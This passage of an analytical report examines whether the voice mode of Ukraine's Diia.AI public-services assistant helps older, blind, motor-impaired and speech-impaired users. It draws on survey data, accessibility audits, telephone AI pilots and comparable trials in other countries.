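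If 88% of people succeeded with the menu, 85% by typing to the assistant and 78% by speaking to it, then chat would lower the success rate by three percentage points and speech by another seven. In that case, the developers should work on speech first. The testers would need about 200 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 80% and 90%, and almost 700 in each to detect one between 85% and 90%.

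The ministry could learn a lot from its own records before anyone recruits volunteers for a test. If someone orders a second income certificate within an hour, the first may have covered the wrong months. If someone types a question immediately after saying it, the speech recogniser may have transcribed it wrongly. Neither sign is conclusive, but the ministry could publish both rates every month without revealing anything about individual users. An outside team should still choose the test questions and mark the answers, because the ministry owns and promotes the assistant.

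## Whom voice helps and whom it leaves out

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation presents voice as a means of inclusion as well as a convenience. At the launch, it said voice chat would help people who find it hard to type or read from a screen, and that the government was becoming "accessible to absolutely everyone". In her column for 24 Канал, Valeriia Koval said voice would help older people, people with impaired sight and people who cannot type because they are on the move. She compared the experience to talking to a consultant at an administrative service centre, where Ukrainians use government services in person. РБК-Україна also included people with impaired movement among those voice would help.

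Much of the case for voice applies equally to the typed chat. Apolitical argues that people no longer need to know which portal or form to look for because they can describe what they need in plain language, but they could already do that by typing. Voice lets people speak instead of type and listen instead of read, so it should matter most to people whose main obstacle is typing or reading.

No source for the ministry's case cites a trial with older or disabled users. Apolitical's satisfaction score of over 80% combines all users and predates voice requests.

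### Older people

The best evidence on older Ukrainians comes from a telephone survey of 2,015 adults that the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology conducted for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) between 19 September and 5 October 2025. UNDP published the results as *Analytical Report “Public opinion on state electronic services in Ukraine in 2025”* (2026). The survey covers government-held territory and excludes Ukrainians who moved abroad after the full-scale invasion. The table uses the institute's full report.

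| | All adults | Over 65 | People with disabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use the internet | 7% | 28% | 14% |
| Used Diia in the past year | 48% | 23% | 32% |
| Used no electronic public service in the past year | 38% | 56% | 41% |
| *Reasons given by those who used none:* | | | |
| Had no need | 77% | 61% | 61% |
| Lacked the skills | 22% | 43% | 42% |
| Had no device with internet access | 15% | 33% | 16% |

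People could give several reasons. Of everyone over 65, about 24% stayed away at least partly because they lacked the skills (43% of 56%), and about 18% at least partly because they had no suitable device. Voice might help some of the 24%, but it can't help the 18% until they have a device. The survey included only about 380 people over 65 and 250 with disabilities, so differences of a few percentage points between the groups mean little.

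"Lacked the skills" could also mean many things. Speaking would help someone who types slowly, but not someone who is afraid of pressing the wrong button or cannot remember a password. Among people of all ages who lacked the skills, nearly half did not want to learn them. Another 28% would like their children, grandchildren or other relatives to teach them. For this group, voice may be most useful because a relative can explain it in a minute.

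The Ukrainian Media and Communication Institute's *Artificial Intelligence for Older Adults* (2026) reports from focus groups that people over 60 are open to using AI, contrary to the stereotype that it is for the young. Focus groups can't show how widely this view is shared. The share of people over 65 who used at least one electronic public service also rose from 26% to 39% between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, months before Diia.AI gained voice features.

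Digital State UA's *96% of Ukrainians Now Have Digital Skills* reports a 2025 survey in which 96% had at least some digital skills, but only 58% had basic skills or better. The 38% who have some skills but fall short of the basic level are plausible users for a voice assistant, provided they can reach the chat.

### Blind and partially sighted people

Many blind people already use a screen reader, a program that reads out whatever they have selected on a computer or phone, including buttons, menus and error messages. *Використання допоміжних технологій людьми з інвалідністю* ("Use of assistive technologies by people with disabilities") (Popov, 2023) reports an online survey of 307 people, conducted for UNDP in August and September 2023. About 84% had impaired sight, and 56% used a screen reader. The most common screen readers were NVDA on Windows and TalkBack on Android, both free.

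Мінсоцполітики (2026), Ukraine's social policy ministry, was looking for an economical use of public money and concluded that free screen readers largely meet the needs of people with impaired sight or dyslexia. Popov's respondents were less satisfied. Only 17% said they had all the technology they needed, and 27% wanted better Ukrainian speech synthesis. His interviewees complained that Apple's Ukrainian voice stressed words wrongly and sometimes read numbers incomprehensibly. Google's voice expanded abbreviations by guesswork, for example reading *ст.* as "station". Volunteers, many of them blind programmers, maintained most of the alternatives.

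A good Ukrainian voice in Diia.AI is worth having, but it reads out much less than a screen reader does. It speaks only the assistant's replies, while a blind person also needs to hear the login page, the settings and the name of the button that starts voice mode. Anyone who can reach that button without sight is probably already using a screen reader, which can also read out the replies in the typed chat.

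Experienced users may even prefer the screen reader. Popov found that 29% of respondents used Newfon, a robotic voice, because it stays intelligible at high speed. Ihor Kushnir, an IT specialist at a training centre of the Ukrainian Society of the Blind, told him that users either work very fast with a robotic voice or give up speed to hear a human one. A 60-word reply takes 24 seconds at 150 words a minute, but only eight at three times that speed. The ministry has not said whether users can speed up Diia.AI's voice.

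Diia.AI's spoken replies and the screen reader could also interfere with each other. If the page sends each new message to the screen reader, the user may hear both voices read the same reply at once, and without headphones the microphone may pick up the screen reader. Developers can prevent this only if they test the feature with people who use screen readers every day.

People who have recently lost their sight are the most likely to gain. Popov's experts agreed that this group prefers human-like voices, which take less time to get used to. People with low vision may gain too, since many can find a large button but tire of reading paragraphs. In the survey, 39% of respondents reported low vision and 29% used a magnifier. But only 3% were over 65, so the survey provides little information about people who lose their sight in old age.

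A blind user who orders an income certificate must be able to read it to notice if it covers the wrong months. Just over half of Popov's respondents preferred Word documents, and about a fifth preferred PDFs, which are common on government sites. A screen reader cannot read a scanned PDF because it contains only a picture of the text. According to UNDP's *Ministry of Digital Transformation improves Diia portal* (2025), developers have made the portal's PDFs more accessible. Reading the certificate's dates aloud would be a simple further safeguard.

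Neither the Society of the Blind nor the National Assembly of People with Disabilities, whose member organisations helped to distribute Popov's questionnaire, appears to have published an assessment of Diia.AI's voice mode. Popov argues that the separate versions many government sites provide for people with impaired sight do nothing for accessibility and even create extra barriers. Only 26% of his respondents used them, and 31% had never noticed them. The ministry would repeat the mistake if it treated voice as a substitute for pages that work with a screen reader.

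### People who find typing hard

The benefit of voice is clearer for people with a tremor, an injured hand or limited reach. Typing *Мені потрібна довідка про доходи* ("I need an income certificate") takes 32 key presses, which voice replaces with one press and a few seconds of speech.

Keyboard dictation already offers something similar to Diia.AI's voice mode, and it also works in the app and in ordinary forms. Users can correct the dictated words in the message box, but must then press "send" and read the answer. Voice mode saves those steps, which matters if every press is an effort, but it may give users less chance to catch a mistake.

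Correcting dictated text can take up most of the time that dictation saves. In a small American experiment published in 2013, Shiri Azenkot and Nicole Lee asked eight blind people to compose text on a phone by speech and with the on-screen keyboard. Speech was nearly five times as fast, but participants spent about 80% of their time reviewing and editing the transcribed text. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, and Diia.AI's users should need to make fewer corrections than someone dictating a letter, because a language model can interpret a request that contains a few wrong words.

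Popov's survey included 29 people with impaired movement of the hands or arms, too few to show what the group wants. One respondent wrote in "good-quality voice typing" as a technology they lacked. The questionnaire did not offer it as an option, so others may have wanted it too.

### People who cannot hear, speak clearly or speak in private

Voice mode doesn't help deaf users, but it doesn't put them at a disadvantage as long as the typed chat keeps the same functions. Some deaf Ukrainians use sign language as their first language and find official written Ukrainian difficult, so plain wording would help them more than any change to the audio. Surveys tend to miss this group. Popov's survey included nine respondents with impaired hearing, and the sociology institute interviewed people by telephone.

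Speech impairments are a more serious problem for the ministry's case, because they often accompany difficulty with typing. Cerebral palsy, a stroke or a brain injury can affect both the hands and the voice. Developers train most speech recognisers on typical speech. In 2021, researchers at Google reported on 432 English speakers with speech impairments and found that models adapted to each person's voice were much more accurate than standard ones. The ministry has announced no such adaptation for Diia.AI, so a feature intended for people who cannot type may not work for those with slurred speech.

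Other people can speak but lack the privacy to do so. A displaced family may share one room, and someone asking about a debt, a disability benefit or a divorce may not want relatives or neighbours to hear. Headphones keep only the reply private. Users who can type can switch to text in the same conversation, which makes the combined chat more useful than a telephone line.

### What people need before they can speak to it

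Before making a voice request, a person must have a device and a working connection, log in, and find the right page on the portal.

In Popov's survey, 53% preferred a smartphone for important tasks such as banking and public services, and 22% preferred a computer. But phone users who are used to the Diia app have to leave it to find the voice button, which is not in the app.

Logging in requires skills that voice is supposed to make unnecessary, such as entering a password or confirming an identity in a banking app. Diia.AI cannot help with this step because it is available only after login. The login page may also be hard to use. Popov's *Вебдоступність сайтів державних органів влади* (2026) ("Web accessibility of government websites") gives the state's shared identification site 5 points out of 10 for basic accessibility, the same score as in every year since 2021. The site failed on text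 contrast and on showing keyboard users which item they had selected. If Diia's login passes through this site, some people with low vision will have trouble before they reach the portal.

The portal does much better. Between 2023 and 2025 its basic score rose from 2 to 10. In a closer check against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, it met 94% of the criteria and shared first place among five sites. Developers had labelled the buttons for screen readers, improved contrast and adapted the section where users log in to their accounts. These changes probably help more blind people than the new voice feature does.

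It falls short of the "barrier-free access" to all the site's features that UNDP announced in December 2025. Popov's method treats anything below 100% as non-compliance. All five sites had images with missing or inadequate descriptions, and on some of them keyboard users could not reach controls such as the button that opens a chat. The report does not list the sites with that fault. The centre that helped carry out the audit belongs to the state enterprise Diia and had also updated the portal, so it was partly assessing its own work. The audit ended more than six months before voice launched, so it did not cover the sound-wave button, the consent setting or the microphone request.

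Unreliable connections are the least predictable barrier. A spoken exchange breaks up if the connection fails halfway through, whereas a typed message can wait until the signal returns. Frequent attacks on Ukraine's power supply make this a problem for people of every age, especially those who cannot type instead.

### Help by telephone

A telephone line avoids most of these obstacles. The sociology institute's earlier research found that 99% of adults had a mobile phone, and a call needs no internet access, login or screen. When the institute asked people to choose up to three important features of an electronic service, 21% chose a phone number to call if something goes wrong. It was the most common choice among people with disabilities, at 20%.

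Two ministries plan to use AI on the telephone. In July 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Economy announced a pilot of an ElevenLabs-based assistant for the State Employment Service. The assistant takes calls around the clock, including during air raid alerts, when human operators cannot answer.

| | What the Ministry of Economy reports |
|---|---|
| Calls during the pilot | Nearly 2,700 |
| Outside business hours | The assistant takes all calls |
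| During working hours | It handles about 20% of routine inquiries |
| Next step | From about 4,000 to 80,000 calls a month |

The clearest gain is that callers can get an answer at night. But the ministry counts calls answered rather than problems solved. It gives no results by age or disability and does not say how many callers asked for a person. If ElevenLabs' factual error rate of below 2% is a share of calls, up to 1,600 calls a month could include a false answer once the service reaches 80,000 calls a month.

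The ministry says the assistant leaves operators free for more complex cases, but it does not explain how a caller reaches an operator. During the day the system could transfer the call. At night or during an alert there may be nobody to take it, and the caller would need a promised callback. A way to reach an operator is especially important for older callers and people with speech impairments, because the recogniser is more likely to misunderstand them.

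In spring 2026, Borniakov promised the other assistant for the Ministry of Digital Transformation's hotline. It is a spoken version of the ministry's support consultant and would advise callers 24 hours a day, dev.ua reported. The ministry has published no call numbers or plan for transferring callers to staff. In July, the Ministry of Economy still described its own assistant as the first generative AI to take calls on an official Ukrainian hotline, which suggests the other assistant was not yet in service.

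Neither ministry has said that callers can order documents. Advice needs no login, but an income certificate does, and checking a caller's identity securely by telephone is difficult. For now, the telephone reaches more people, but the portal can do more for its users. It would help to have operators who can guide callers through the portal. Deaf people would still need a text or sign-language alternative.

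### Trials in other countries

Governments have published little about how well voice assistants serve older or disabled people. The closest precedent is Nadia, a talking avatar voiced by the actor Cate Blanchett, which Australia's National Disability Insurance Agency developed with disabled people to answer questions about disability support. The agency shelved Nadia before it opened to the public. Australian media reported in 2017 that it could take more than 30 seconds to respond. Today's models are far faster, so this delay is unlikely to recur in Ukraine. Involving disabled people from the start is worth copying, but the ministry has not reported doing anything similar for Diia.AI's voice.

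Britain's Government Digital Service has better data, though for a typed assistant. In late 2023 it invited about 1,000 people to try a chatbot that answered questions using the government's website. Nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, but staff judged the accuracy too low for an official site. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the accuracy result does not apply to current ones. But users can still be satisfied with answers that staff would judge inaccurate, and this may be more common among blind or inexperienced users who only hear the answer and find it harder to check.

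An American study has the participants most similar to the older people the ministry has in mind. In 2020, Alisha Pradhan and colleagues reported on seven older adults who rarely used technology and had an Amazon smart speaker at home for three weeks. They regularly used it to look up information but were less willing to use it for reminders because it was not reliable enough. Seven people are too few to represent a population, but the result supports the idea that speech can attract people who avoid computers.

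However, the conditions were much easier than on the Diia portal. A smart speaker responds to its name, so users don't have to find a page or log in through their bank before each session. A Ukrainian trial should therefore begin at the login page, with people using their own phones and screen readers. If the researchers logged everyone in and opened the chat for them, they would miss the point where many older people give up.
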